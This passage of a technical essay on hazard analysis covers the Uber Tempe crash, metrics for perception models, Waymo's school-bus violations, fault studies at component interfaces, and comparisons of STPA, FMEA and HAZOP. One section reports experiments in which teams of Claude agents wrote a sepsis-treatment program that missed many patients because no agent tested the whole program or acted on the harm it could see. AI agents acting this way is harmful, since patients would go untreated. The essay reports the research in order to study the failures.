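Volvo simulated how its system would have responded to 20 variations of the woman's movements. The system braked 1.4 seconds before impact, and the car avoided her in 17 variations and hit her at less than 16 km/h in the other three. The car could avoid her without stopping if braking delayed it long enough for her to walk past.

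This result is somewhat optimistic because the simulation assumed perfect sensors and a woman walking in a straight line at a constant speed, and the car was travelling at about the highest speed for which Volvo had designed its pedestrian braking. But when Thatcham Research, a British test organisation, reproduced the situation on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle, a standard XC90 either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly.

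After the crash, Uber moved its radars to another frequency and agreed with Volvo on when each system would have priority, so both systems could run together. The obstacle had been real, but engineers could remove it by designing how the two systems interacted.

### Scores that do not measure driving

Uber's classifier could have scored respectably on a standard test. Most tests of detectors treat each image separately, so they count wrong labels but not how often one person's label changes from one image to the next. They also usually give every pedestrian the same weight.

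For example, suppose a test set contains 1,000 pedestrians, of whom 20 are in the car's path. One version of Detect finds 900 of them, including all 20. A new version finds 940, but only 14 of the 20. The new version meets the same requirement by a wider margin, because it finds 94% of pedestrians instead of 90%, but it misses 30% of those in the car's path, up from zero.

Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) showed a related problem in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*. They trained networks to steer from camera images, scored them against recorded driving, and then let them drive in a simulator. Two networks with the same average error on the recordings could differ greatly in how well they drove. When a network is driving, a steering mistake moves the car and changes everything the network receives afterwards, but the images in a recording stay the same whatever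 the network does. Choosing a better error measure and better test data made the scores considerably more informative about driving performance.

That experiment concerned steering networks. For detectors, Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, proposed a score based on how detection errors change a planner's output. They run the same planner twice, once with the true objects and once with the detected ones, and measure how far apart the two plans are. Missing a pedestrian in front of the bumper therefore worsens the score much more than missing a car parked in a side street.

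However, such a score inherits the planner's mistakes. If a planner's predictions never include people crossing away from a crosswalk, a detector's failure to detect them will hardly change the plan or lower the detector's score. Uber could have used this kind of score in 2018 and still not discovered the missing requirement for jaywalkers.

More recent work tries to make tests on recordings more like real driving. In *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025) start with real scenes and generate extra views from positions the car might have reached. They give most weight to the positions where the planner would probably have taken the car. Their score explains about 80% of the variation in results from a full simulation, compared with 70% for the best earlier method. The score is useful for choosing between planners, but it leaves about a fifth of the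 variation unexplained, and the full simulation only approximates real driving.

### Changes that spread through training

Scores like these matter most when a team replaces one version of a component with another. With ordinary software, engineers can often tell which other parts a change will affect. Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google argued in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015) that learned components make this much harder. When engineers change one input and retrain a model, the model may use every other input differently. The paper calls this entanglement and sums it up as "Changing Anything Changes Everything", a principle that also covers training settings and data selection.

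If the developers of Detect add thousands of images of rain to its training data, for instance, they may also unintentionally change how the network responds to a dry street at dusk.

Entanglement between components is harder to notice, because different teams may own them. Sculley and colleagues describe a model that has learned to compensate for a badly calibrated input, so correcting the input makes the model worse. Suppose Detect has always been overconfident, so Track's programmers made it discard any box with a score below 0.9. The Detect team then recalibrates the network so that its scores match how often it is right. A pedestrian who used to score 0.95 now scores 0.8, and Track discards the box. As with the "flaps extended" signal, the format of the data did not change.

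When a system combines two models, its safety also depends on how often both fail on the same input. Suppose a car brakes if either of two pedestrian recognisers detects someone. If each misses 7% of pedestrians and their errors are independent, both miss about 0.5%. The team then retrains the first recogniser on the second one's training images, and its miss rate falls to 5%. If the second also misses three-fifths of the pedestrians that the first still misses, both now miss 3%. The car misses about six times as many pedestrians as before, although one recogniser has improved and the other has not changed.

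Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021) found in *Fixes That Fail* that improving one model could make downstream models worse, even after those were retrained on its new output. They called such changes self-defeating improvements and produced them in a realistic system that estimates distances from a pair of cameras and then detects cars and pedestrians.

To explain how this can happen, they divided the error of the later model into parts:

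- **Upstream error** comes from what the first model gets wrong or leaves out. Even an ideal detector could not recover it.
- **Approximation error** arises because the chosen type of detector cannot make full use of the output it receives.
- **Estimation error** arises because the detector has only a limited number of training examples.

The first model's own score need not track any of these errors. For example, a more detailed output could raise the estimation error, because the detector would need more examples to learn from it. The upstream error can also rise while the score improves, if the score measures something other than what the detector needs.

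Stereo cameras, for example, calculate the distance to an object as f × b / d, where f is the focal length in pixels, b is the gap between the two cameras, and d is the disparity, the number of pixels the object shifts between the two images. If f is 700 pixels and b is half a metre, an object five metres away has a disparity of 70 pixels, and one 35 metres away has a disparity of 10. An error of one pixel changes the nearer distance by about seven centimetres and the farther one by almost four metres.

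Suppose nine-tenths of the pixels in the test images show nearby things and the rest show things 35 metres away. A new network halves the error on the nearby pixels from 1 pixel to 0.5, but raises the error at 35 metres from 0.5 pixels to 0.8. Its average error falls from 0.95 pixels to 0.53, an excellent result for the team that built it, but the error in the distance to a pedestrian 35 metres away grows from 1.8 metres to 3.0. Retraining could teach the detector to correct a constant bias, but not an error that varies unpredictably between images.

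A similar change has already caused trouble on public roads. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had long included a feature that moves its cars out of the way of priority vehicles such as buses. In August 2025 it released software with a new method for predicting what other road users intend to do. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the new predictions sometimes led a car that had stopped for a school bus to treat itself as an obstruction and drive on while the bus's red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. This is illegal because children may be crossing.

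The older feature had not caused this behaviour before the predictions changed. Waymo does not say whether the new method is more accurate or whether the change involved retraining. The case shows that changing one function can make another, unchanged function dangerous, but it does not show that the change was an improvement. Waymo linked the fault to 12 traffic citations and no collisions. Between 5 and 17 November 2025, it updated the cars so that staying stopped for a school bus takes priority over clearing the way.

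### School buses and remote assistance

The violations continued. Tanya Topka, who directs the defects office at the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), had written to Waymo about 19 incidents that the school district in Austin, Texas, had documented. School Transportation News reported in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* that the district had counted 24 by mid-January 2026 and had again asked Waymo not to operate while pupils were travelling to and from school.

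One of the later incidents involved a person as well as software. On the morning of 12 January, a Waymo car with nobody inside approached a school bus from the opposite direction. The bus was picking up children, with its lights flashing and its stop arms out. The NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), gives this sequence:

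1. The Waymo car stopped, the first vehicle to do so.
2. Three other vehicles drove past the bus.
3. The Waymo car sent a question to a remote assistance agent: "is this a school bus with active signals?"
4. Another vehicle passed the bus.
5. The agent, in Novi, Michigan, answered "No".
6. The Waymo car drove past the bus with the stop arms still extended, and the vehicle behind it followed.

There was no crash, and the NTSB has not determined a probable cause. Its account shows that the agent gave a wrong answer and that the car then drove on, but not why the agent answered "No", what the agent could see, or whether the car would have stayed where it was without the answer.

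Waymo describes this kind of help as advice in *Advice, not control* (2026), saying that its remote staff do not drive or continuously monitor the cars. They answer specific questions from the automated system, which can use or reject their answers. Seven companies, including Waymo, assured a US senator that their systems would ignore dangerous advice. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the office of Senator Edward J. Markey, argues that the January incident casts doubt on that assurance, and asks whether the agent had a US driving licence and whether a slow connection had delivered outdated information.

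No public evidence supports either explanation. Waymo gives a typical one-way delay of 150 milliseconds for its American centres. A delay that short would hardly matter for a stationary bus, but investigators have not published the delay in this exchange.

Whatever the cause turns out to be, this division of responsibility makes the software's check on a person's answers weakest for the questions the car is most likely to send. The car requests help when its software is uncertain, but the software needs independent evidence to reject a wrong answer. If it cannot determine whether a bus's signals are active, it has little basis for overruling a person who says they are not.

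The question also combined two facts, so "no" could mean either that the vehicle was not a school bus or that it was a school bus with its signals off. Separate questions would let the software compare each answer with its own estimate. If the cameras had identified a school bus with high confidence and the agent said it wasn't one, the software should at least ask a second question. Nothing suggests that the agent in Michigan misunderstood the question, but an analyst who applied guide words to this interface would have good reason to examine its wording.

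Waymo could instead require a car to stay stopped until its own sensors show that the signals are off. The car would then no longer depend on the agent, but if it mistook a parked bus for a loading one, it could block the road indefinitely. Uber delayed its braking because of the same conflict between missed hazards and false alarms.

NHTSA opened its first evaluation of Waymo's behaviour around school buses in October 2025. On 6 November 2026 it replaced this with a recall query covering 2,895 cars, to examine whether Waymo's software update was adequate. Most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after Waymo said it had updated every car, according to *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a Reuters report in Claims Journal.

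That count shows that the update did not stop the violations, but the update may still have reduced them. The period after the update lasted almost a year, while the faulty software had been in wide use for only about two months. Waymo's cars were also driving more, going from about two million miles a week when the first evaluation opened to more than four million by February 2026. A fair comparison would need the number of violations per encounter with a stopped school bus, which is not public.

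Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) quotes Waymo's response that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. A lack of citations is weaker evidence than a lack of violations, because a citation depends on someone recording the car and reporting it. NHTSA still has to determine what caused the later incidents. They may involve remote advice, the older feature for priority vehicles, or something that neither the recall nor the NTSB has described.

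## Whether hazards really concentrate at interfaces

The Tempe crash shows that components can cause harm in combination, but a few well-investigated cases can't show how common this is. If hazards concentrate at interfaces, an analyst with limited time should study the interfaces between functions before the functions themselves. Several researchers have collected large sets of faults and counted where they occur.

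### Spacecraft before and after launch

Lutz (1993), in *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems*, examined 387 software errors found during integration and system testing of the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft. She classed 209 as safety-related because they could have had significant or catastrophic effects.

Behavioural faults, in which the software had the right function but carried it out incorrectly, made up 52% of the safety-related errors on Voyager and 47% on Galileo. The rest were interface faults, omitted operations, and wrong values in conditions or limits. Since the last two categories weren't empty, interface faults made up less than 48% of the errors on Voyager and less than 53% on Galileo.

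Lutz also traced the errors to their human causes. Interface faults came overwhelmingly from poor communication between teams, often between software developers and systems engineers, and seldom from poor communication within one. The other faults came mainly from failures to recognise a requirement, and in nearly half of those cases the requirement was missing. Lutz called interfaces a major source of safety-related errors, but her results give at least as much reason to look for missing requirements.

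The timing of the count also raises the share of interface faults. Programmers usually test their own components before integration, so they have already removed many of the internal faults. Integration is often the first time that two teams' components exchange real data. Even so, interface faults did not clearly form a majority.

In *Operational anomalies as a cause of safety-critical requirements evolution*, Lutz and Mikulski (2002) studied 189 critical anomalies that occurred after launch on seven spacecraft. Engineers targeted the flight software for a change in response to 44 of them. Fifteen of the 44 needed only a code fix, nine needed a fix to the design logic, and 11 led to new requirements. Seven of the new requirements dealt with rare events, and four compensated for hardware that had failed or had limitations. These 11 changes mostly concerned components rather than the connections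 between them.

However, where engineers make a repair can be a poor guide to the cause. Lutz and Mikulski write that "what broke was not always what got fixed". On one spacecraft, a nearby antenna caused noise in some transducers, and their inaccurate readings led to unnecessary resets. The engineers changed the software to compensate. Someone counting repairs would record a change inside a software component, but the cause was a physical interaction between two pieces of hardware that a data-flow diagram would not connect.

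Lutz and Mikulski, in *Resolving Requirements Discovery in Testing and Operations*, compare the same flight anomalies with 326 from the testing of two Mars rovers. Engineers changed the flight software in response to 160 of the test anomalies, and 35 of those involved a missing or incomplete requirement. That is 22%, close to the 25% in flight, but the requirements found in testing came most often from subtle dependencies among software components or between software and hardware, while those found in flight came from rare events and hardware problems.

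This fits the idea that integration testing exposes many interface faults, which engineers then fix. The evidence is weak, because the spacecraft were different and the flight data included only the most critical anomalies. Some misunderstandings also survived until flight. One report described a defect that arose because "deploy" meant closing an instrument's cover.

### Bugs in self-driving software

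*A Comprehensive Study of Autonomous Vehicle Bugs* (Garcia, Feng and colleagues, 2020) classified 499 bugs in Apollo and Autoware, two open-source self-driving systems, and attributed only 11 to misuse of an interface. Incorrect algorithms caused 139 bugs and incorrect configuration caused 136. Among the 140 bugs that directly affected driving, incorrect algorithms caused 70 and interface misuse caused one.

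The study's interface category is narrow, though. It covers mistakes such as calling functions in the wrong order or using an outdated method. If a planner's programmer misunderstood what a predicted position meant, the bug could easily be classified under "algorithm" instead. The table shows how the totals change if other categories also count as interface faults.

| What counts as an interface fault | Share of all 499 bugs | Share of the 140 driving bugs |
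|---|---|---|
| Misuse of an interface | 11 (2%) | 1 (1%) |
| The above, plus wrong data structures and type conversions | 21 (4%) | 6 (4%) |
| The above, plus incorrect configuration | 157 (31%) | 11 (8%) |

There is some reason to include configuration bugs, since many of Autoware's build errors arose from changes in outside components, such as the robotics software it runs on. But 79 of the 136 configuration bugs produced build errors, and a program that doesn't build can't control a car. The widest definition therefore raises the interface share of all bugs much more than the interface share of bugs that affect driving.

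Bugs can be concentrated at interfaces even if few bugs occur there, provided that interfaces make up an even smaller share of the code. Apollo and Autoware together had about 523,000 lines of code. If less than 2.2% of that code, or about 11,500 lines, dealt with interfaces, then even the 11 bugs in the narrow category were more frequent per line than bugs elsewhere. Garcia and colleagues did not measure how much of the code dealt with interfaces, so we can't tell from their count whether interface code is unusually prone to error.

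The result was very different for OpenPilot, a driver-assistance program that works with many makes of car. Tang and colleagues studied 235 of its bugs. According to *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (2022), the largest group, 31%, concerned the interface with different car models, followed by planning and control with 26%. This is plausible for a program that must connect to cars designed by other companies.

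*A Comprehensive Study of Bug-Fix Patterns in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) also examined Apollo and Autoware, and classified their bug fixes. Of 2,473 symptoms, 364 (15%) were associated with fixes to data flow. Data also flows within components, so this is not a count of interface faults either.

All these researchers counted bugs, and most bugs are not hazards. Garcia and colleagues found only five bugs whose reports explicitly described a safety or security problem. It can also be hard to tell from a bug database how a hazard arose. Someone studying Uber's repairs, for example, would probably have attributed the lost history in the Tempe crash to an incorrect algorithm.

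### The same job, whole and divided

Unlike counts, experiments with AI agents can show how dividing a system differently changes the outcome, because researchers can give one job to a single agent or divide it among several copies of the same model. An agent here is a language model that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps.

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked Anthropic's Claude models to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500. The test set had 100 patients, 28 of whom had sepsis, so catching 95% of them would cost at least $1,445 per patient on average. A program that kept to the budget could treat only 14 patients, so it would miss at least half the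 cases. The agents knew both goals and had to choose between them.

In one arrangement, a single agent wrote the whole program. In the other, a manager divided the work into eight modules and gave each to a separate coder. The coders shared a workspace but could not message one another. The researchers typically ran each arrangement about 30 times per model.

With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the teams' programs caught 59 percentage points fewer sepsis cases than the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but about five for Opus 4.1 and one for Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, recommending news articles while avoiding misinformation, the gap was smallest for Mythos Preview, at three points, and ranged from 12 to 17 points for the others. A team that does well on one task may therefore do badly on another.

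To find out why, the researchers had a language model read the transcript of each run and record whether any agent had tested the complete sepsis program, noticed harm to patients and tried to fix it. Across the models, the single agent scored 24 points higher than the team. After the researchers adjusted for those three behaviours, the difference fell to four points and was no longer statistically significant.

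This suggests that the teams did worse largely because nobody checked the whole program or acted on what they found. However, the evidence is a statistical association, and on the news task the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7. The researchers also chose tasks on which earlier work had found a gap, so the effects may be larger than usual.

More communication, through a group chat or several forms of review, did not reliably help, even when the reviews focused on the safety of the whole system. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with a safety lead, a coder who had authority to change any module. On the sepsis task, teams with both scored 32 points higher than ordinary teams and slightly higher than the single agent.

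The main problem in these teams seems to have been a gap in responsibility. A data-flow diagram doesn't show who is responsible for what, so an analyst could check every flow between the eight modules and never ask who would test the finished program.

The coders had a common goal, whereas *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied agents that served different users and competed for a shared resource. It compared one agent acting for everyone with a team in which each user had their own agent, using 77 scenarios in four settings. The table gives results for Claude Opus 5 when the team's agents could communicate.

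| Shared resource | One agent for everyone | One agent per user | What helped the team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64% of the best possible value | 30% | A lead agent told to rank jobs by value |
| Queue for merging code before a release | 92% of the best possible value | 81% | Telling the agents the order of priority |
| Clinic calendar | 84.3% of urgent cases handled properly | 70.5% | Stricter instructions about booking urgent patients |
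| Group order or booking | Honours a particular user's request about twice as often as the team | | Blocking checkout until the agent has read its messages |

The group orders contained a clear interface fault, which a HAZOP team would record as "late". One user had a particular request, such as ordering only a side dish, but another user's agent might place the order. Across four models, the request had been sent to the ordering agent in at least 94% of completed team runs, but it had reached that agent's context, the text the model works from, in only 47% to 67%.

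The researchers then reran failed cases with a check that blocked checkout while messages were unread. Opus 5's teams honoured the request in 73% of these reruns, compared with 46% of reruns with no changes. Letting only a lead agent check out made almost no difference, at 47%, because a lead helps when nobody is setting priorities but doesn't get messages delivered any sooner.

At the clinic, missing information was a smaller part of the problem for Opus 5. In some scenarios, the facts that made a patient urgent arrived over several calls. When Opus 5's teams failed to book a patient in time in these scenarios, at least one agent had all the facts by the end 80% of the time. Its agents often booked a later day instead of moving a routine appointment. Across the clinic scenarios that both kinds of team ran, Opus 5's teams handled 81% of cases properly without direct messages and 70% with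 them. With the strongest set of instructions, the messaging team reached 95%, well above the single agent.

Another problem in larger teams sharing a computing budget was that many agents did nothing. As the teams grew from four agents to 16, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10%.

These experiments are good evidence that dividing a job can cause failures even when the model stays the same. But they do not isolate interface faults, because dividing the job also changes what each agent knows, whose interests it serves and how much work it does.

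### Moving the boundary

The share of bugs found at interfaces in these studies depends on where someone drew the boundaries. In the emergency brake, the two-metre error between camera and bumper lies on the arrow from Track to Predict. If an engineer merges those two functions into one, the error becomes internal to it, but the car still brakes a tenth of a second late.

Suppose a team has found ten faults in the brake. Four are on arrows between functions, and two of those four are between Track and Predict. Merging Track and Predict into one box cuts the interface share from 40% to 20% without changing the car, and splitting the boxes more finely could raise it again. Even with fixed boxes, analysts can disagree about which faults are interface faults. Lutz classed a module's failure to check its incoming data as an omitted operation, but another analyst could reasonably call it an interface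 fault.

Classifications of agent failures have the same difficulty. MAST, a 2025 taxonomy by Cemri and colleagues, covers more than 200 tasks and seven frameworks for running agent teams. It has 14 types of failure in three groups: poor specification or system design, misalignment between agents, and inadequate checking of the result. Only the second group is explicitly about interactions between agents, but the sepsis teams' failure to test the whole program would probably fall under checking.

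Cemri and colleagues studied agents that shared a workspace and a coordinating program. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) examines agents that keep their information private and may act for different people. Three of MAST's failure types, including the loss of conversation history, do not arise there. Other failures have no equivalent in MAST because they require separate users or private information. Moving the boundary therefore changes which failures are possible, as well as what researchers call them.

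Merging two functions changes more than a label if it also changes what each programmer has to know, as Parnas's information hiding does. Redrawing Track and Predict as one box doesn't change how the car behaves, but having one programmer write both might prevent the two-metre error.

The claim that most hazards lie at interfaces is hard to defend, because the counts don't consistently support it and an analyst can change them by redrawing the diagram. It is easier to defend the narrower claim that hazards are likely where the people or agents on either side of a boundary know different things, or where none of them is responsible for the combined result. Lutz's finding about communication between teams and the experiments with agents both support this narrower claim.

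Researchers could test this version by fixing the boundaries before they count faults, for example by recording which team wrote each component. They could then compare faults that involve two teams with faults that involve one, adjusting for how much of the system each group covers. An analyst could not change the result by merging boxes, because the teams would stay the same.

For the emergency brake, this would change where an analyst looks first. If one programmer writes both Track and Predict, the arrow between them deserves less attention than the one from Detect to Track, especially if another company labelled Detect's training images. The data-flow diagram has no box for that company, so the analyst would have to add one.

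## What STPA and the older methods find when compared

Leveson and Thomas write that in every comparison with fault trees, FMEA, HAZOP and similar methods, STPA identified all the causal scenarios that the older methods did and many more, at much lower cost. They report that in some cases the analysts had not been told about an earlier accident, and only those using STPA found its cause.

They cite talks at STPA workshops as evidence. They also argue from theory that the chain-of-failures model behind fault trees is a special case of the accident model behind STPA, so STPA can find everything the older methods find. This argument assumes a perfect analyst, and a real team working to a deadline may miss some of what STPA could find.

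### Whether STPA is itself a decomposition

One appendix to the handbook explains why decomposition does not work for complex, computer-based systems. But the next appendix lists among the basic assumptions of the system concept that systems are "atomistic", meaning that people can separate them into interacting components, and it describes a system as a hierarchy of subsystems that are themselves systems. The handbook's main example follows the same pattern. Leveson and Thomas start with an aircraft, then show its wheel brakes, then the brake control unit within those, and finally divide that unit into a controller for automatic braking and one for the hydraulics. They also split one hazard, an aircraft coming too close to other objects on the ground, into ten smaller ones concerning deceleration, acceleration and steering.

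This looks like a contradiction, but "decomposition" is a name for two activities. People can divide a system simply to describe it. They can also study each piece alone and then calculate a property of the whole from the separate results. For example, if six functions must all work and they fail independently, the reliability of the whole is

R = R₁ × R₂ × R₃ × R₄ × R₅ × R₆

If each function is 99.9% reliable, the system's reliability, R, is 99.4%. The engineer can calculate this without knowing anything else about how the functions affect one another. Leveson and Thomas reject this calculation but not the division of a system into parts, which STPA analysts also use to describe systems.

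The same defence also applies to most of the older methods. A HAZOP team examines one flow at a time but judges each deviation by its effect on the whole plant, and an FMEA analyst traces each failure upward to the whole car. STPA also proceeds piece by piece. It differs in that its pieces are commands, the analyst judges each command against the state of the whole system, and the work starts from losses. Trials can test whether those differences help people find more hazards.

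### Twenty-one students and three methods

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, compared fault trees, FMEA and STPA at the University of Stuttgart. They divided 21 students into three groups of seven, and each group analysed a train door controller, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-warning system. Each group used a different method on each system, and no two groups used the same method on the same system. The students had two hours of training in a method and then two hours to apply it. Each group merged its members' findings into one list of software safety requirements for each system, making nine lists in all.

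| Method | "Recall" | Types of requirement covered | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault trees | 0.231 | 40% | 88 |
| FMEA | 0.326 | 63% | 94 |
| STPA | 0.443 | 70% | 116 |

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner calculated recall by dividing the number of requirements from one method by the number from all three, so the three figures add up to exactly 1. Recall normally means the share of the right answers that somebody found, but nobody had a list of right answers here. If the groups had written 10, 15 and 20 requirements, the scores would have been 0.22, 0.33 and 0.44, regardless of whether the requirements were any good. The figures therefore show only that students using STPA wrote the most requirements.

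The coverage score is better protected against padding, because a tenth requirement of the same type adds nothing to it. But the types come partly from a NASA guidebook and partly from Leveson's own classification of control flaws. One type is "missing feedback", which analysts using STPA are supposed to look for. Even with that advantage, STPA's coverage was only seven percentage points higher than FMEA's.

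The experiment rewarded broad lists of requirements, which put fault trees at a different kind of disadvantage. A fault tree explains one bad event that someone has already named, so it is a poor tool for producing such a list.

The STPA groups worked 23% longer than the FMEA groups, which contradicts the claim that STPA takes much less effort. They also found a 36% larger share of the requirements, so they were slightly more productive per minute. They used an average of 116 of the 120 minutes allowed, so they may have run out of time. Most of the students were new to all three methods, and an engineer with twenty years of FMEA experience might do much better with it. The difference in recall between STPA and FMEA was statistically significant, but it is based on only three lists per method.

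### A collision-avoidance system analysed twice

A second comparison used a system very like the emergency brake (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017, *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*). Radar and cameras feed an object detector, a program estimates the chance of a collision, and the car warns the driver and then brakes. Sulaman had already published an STPA of this system. Beer, a testing consultant, carried out an FMEA from the same documents without seeing Sulaman's results.

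The STPA produced 22 hazards and the FMEA 21, which the researchers matched to get 30 distinct entries. The article says that 13 hazards were common to both, but two of the STPA hazards each matched two from the FMEA, so only 11 of the 30 entries are common. The researchers also sorted the hazards by type, and the figures in the last column are calculated from their percentages.

| Found with | Entries | Of these, interactions between components |
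|---|---|---|
| Both methods | 11 | 3 |
| STPA only | 11 | 2 |
| FMEA only | 8 | 0 |

STPA missed eight of 19 entries (42%), so it did not find everything that FMEA found. It found all five interaction hazards, while FMEA found three. Leveson and Thomas would predict that STPA does better on these hazards, but a difference of two hazards between two people is weak support.

The specific hazards found are more informative than the totals. Only the STPA included ghost braking, which is braking in response to a false signal, and it did so for three different signals. This is probably because STPA makes the analyst consider, for every command, what happens if the controller gives it when it shouldn't. The STPA was also the only analysis to include wrong input from the object detector, as opposed to no input.

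Only the FMEA included a failure to switch from automatic to manual braking. Beer gave this a risk score of 80 out of 125, and no other failure scored higher. It concerns the moment when responsibility passes from the machine to the driver, the sort of interface that STPA is supposed to be good at analysing. Sulaman had analysed 14 signals, including one that the driver uses to reset the system, but none was a command to switch to manual braking. Sulaman therefore could not apply STPA's four questions about unsafe commands to it.

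Neither analyst found a hazard that the researchers classed as human error, although the driver can intervene at any time. Sulaman and colleagues suggest this is because the system involves too little human input. After the Tempe crash, that explanation is hard to accept, since the system warns a driver and waits for a response. None of the 22 STPA entries mentions a following vehicle.

The totals depend on how the hazards are grouped. Three of the STPA entries describe the same unwanted braking, and three others describe the engine's torque failing to drop. Merging each group into one entry would reduce the hazards unique to STPA from 11 to 7. The FMEA list might shrink in the same way. Leveson and Thomas would not call most of these entries hazards, because the entries describe faulty signals inside the car rather than states of the whole car.

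The overlap allows a rough estimate of how many hazards both analysts missed. The FMEA included 11 of the 22 entries from the STPA, or half. If it included half of all hazards, its 19 entries imply a total of 38, eight more than the two analysts found together. The true number is probably higher, because this calculation assumes that every hazard is equally easy to find, whereas obvious hazards tend to appear on everyone's list.

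Sulaman had researched safety methods for about five years and Beer had about 20 years in industry, so nobody can separate the effect of the method from that of the analyst. By the analysts' own estimates, the two analyses took about the same time. The study still has an advantage over most earlier comparisons of STPA with methods like FMEA, which, as Sulaman and colleagues point out, were done by people who had developed STPA or helped to develop it.

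Some of those earlier results are impressive, but they don't show how much STPA itself contributed. One team compared an STPA of a Japanese cargo spacecraft with the fault trees used to certify it, and reported that STPA found all the causes in the fault trees plus new ones in software and system design. Another found 19 safety requirements for an air traffic procedure that were missing from two official documents. An enthusiastic team that reanalyzes a system will usually find something new, whatever method it uses, so to credit STPA we would need to know what a second FMEA would have added.

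### Comparisons of procedures

Other studies compare what the methods require or how engineers regard them. In *Comparison of the HAZOP, FMEA, FRAM, and STPA Methods*, Sun, Li and Zio (2021) judged the four methods for an automatic emergency brake, using a model that psychologists and business researchers use to study why people accept new technology. This is a sensible way to find out whether a car maker's staff would use a method, but an engineer can find a method useful and easy and still miss a hazard. The researchers also discuss combining the four.

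*A comparison of hazard analysis methods capability for safety requirements generation* compares functional hazard assessment with STPA and concludes that STPA is better for systems with a lot of interacting software. *A comparative study of STPA-Extension and the UFoI-E method* applies two newer methods, which cover safety and security together, to a design for an autonomous ship. It notes that few studies have compared such methods in practice.

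In *An Analysis of Early-Stage Functional Safety Analysis Methods*, Shefa and Topcu (2025) reviewed the literature on functional hazard assessment, FMEA and a simulation method called functional failure identification and propagation (FFIP), but left out STPA. They scored the three methods on eight capabilities and credited only FFIP with finding emergent behaviour and following the effects of several failures at once. They credited the two older methods with ranking risks, which FFIP does not do.

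In FFIP, engineers link each function to the components that perform it and give every component a set of normal and failed states. They then simulate a fault and check whether each function stays healthy, becomes degraded or is lost. In the emergency brake, a wet lens might degrade Detect and leave Track with nothing to follow. Early versions passed faults only along intended connections. Researchers later added unintended ones because a failure can also spread between parts with no direct link, as when one substation shuts down and its load overloads neighbouring substations.

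The scores describe what each method is designed to do, and they slightly underrate functional hazard assessment. Shefa and Topcu describe that method as including the examination of combinations of functions, but they mark it as unable to deal with multiple failures or interactions. FFIP also has a problem with learned components. When Detect misses a child in a dark coat, the camera, the computer and the network are all in their normal states, so the simulation has no fault to start from unless an engineer has already identified dark coats as a possible cause of missed detections.

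Car makers seem willing to use several methods without waiting for one to prove best. A guide from the German car industry's association, VDA (2025), has separate sections on FMEA, fault trees, HAZOP and STPA, among other methods, and a chapter on risk analysis along the integration chain.

### What STPA can miss

The missing switch to manual braking shows how much the analysis depends on the diagram. Leveson and Thomas reassure beginners that mistaking a command for feedback rarely matters, because an analyst who overlooks a late command in one step will find the same problem as late feedback in the next. This applies to an arrow with the wrong label, but if nobody drew the arrow, the analyst can recover it only through the list of responsibilities.

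Some interactions would not appear even in a careful diagram, because a control structure usually leaves out physical effects, such as a fire spreading from one component to its neighbour. In the Tempe test car, an STPA would very probably have exposed the conflict between the two braking systems' commands, because the diagram would show two controllers with arrows to the same brakes. But the diagram would not show that the two systems' radar signals could interfere, because neither set of radars commands the other or reports to it.

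Leveson and Thomas allow horizontal arrows between controllers at the same level, for information that one controller deliberately sends to another. An analyst could also add an arrow for radar interference, but would have to think of the interference first.

In *Identifying hazardous system behaviour*, Baumgart and Punnekkat raise a different objection, based on a quarry where driverless haulers carry rock between crushers. A central system called Fleet Control normally directs the haulers. To drive one by remote control, an operator sends Fleet Control a request. If Fleet Control approves the request, it signals the hauler to accept commands from the remote control. The operator can later return control of the hauler to Fleet Control.

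A first brainstorming session with STPA produced 15 unsafe control actions for this exchange. For example, Fleet Control might release a hauler that nobody requested, and the hauler could then move with no one in charge of it. Baumgart and Punnekkat consider STPA useful for finding such problems. But the analyst examines one message at a time, which they argue makes it impossible to find hazards that involve a combination of messages, a cascade of failures or a disagreement between machines about the current state.

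Suppose the operator hands a hauler back and Fleet Control marks it as automatic again, but the message telling the hauler to switch never arrives. Fleet Control now plans routes for a machine that is still waiting for the remote control. Both are working correctly given the information they have. Baumgart and Punnekkat also worry about deadlocks, in which each machine waits for the other, and about safe states that a machine cannot reach from where it is.

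"Impossible" is too strong, because Leveson and Thomas say that the context of an unsafe action can include earlier actions and the states of the controllers. An analyst asking why Fleet Control's process model might be wrong could easily think of a lost message. But STPA has no way of making sure that the analyst has considered every combination, and just four machines with five possible states each have 625 combined states. Baumgart and Punnekkat therefore add Petri nets, diagrams in which tokens move from place to place as the system changes state, and use them to look for inconsistent states. This works for a protocol with a few defined states but would be much harder for a trained network, whose behaviour depends on the image it receives.

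The last weakness, which STPA shares with every method here, is that its results depend on the analyst. Language models make this easy to measure, because researchers can change the analyst while keeping the method and system the same. In *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, two pairs of models each carried out an STPA of the same analysis tool. The stronger pair's analysis contained 18 of the researchers' 21 principles for how such a tool should behave, and the weaker pair's contained 12.

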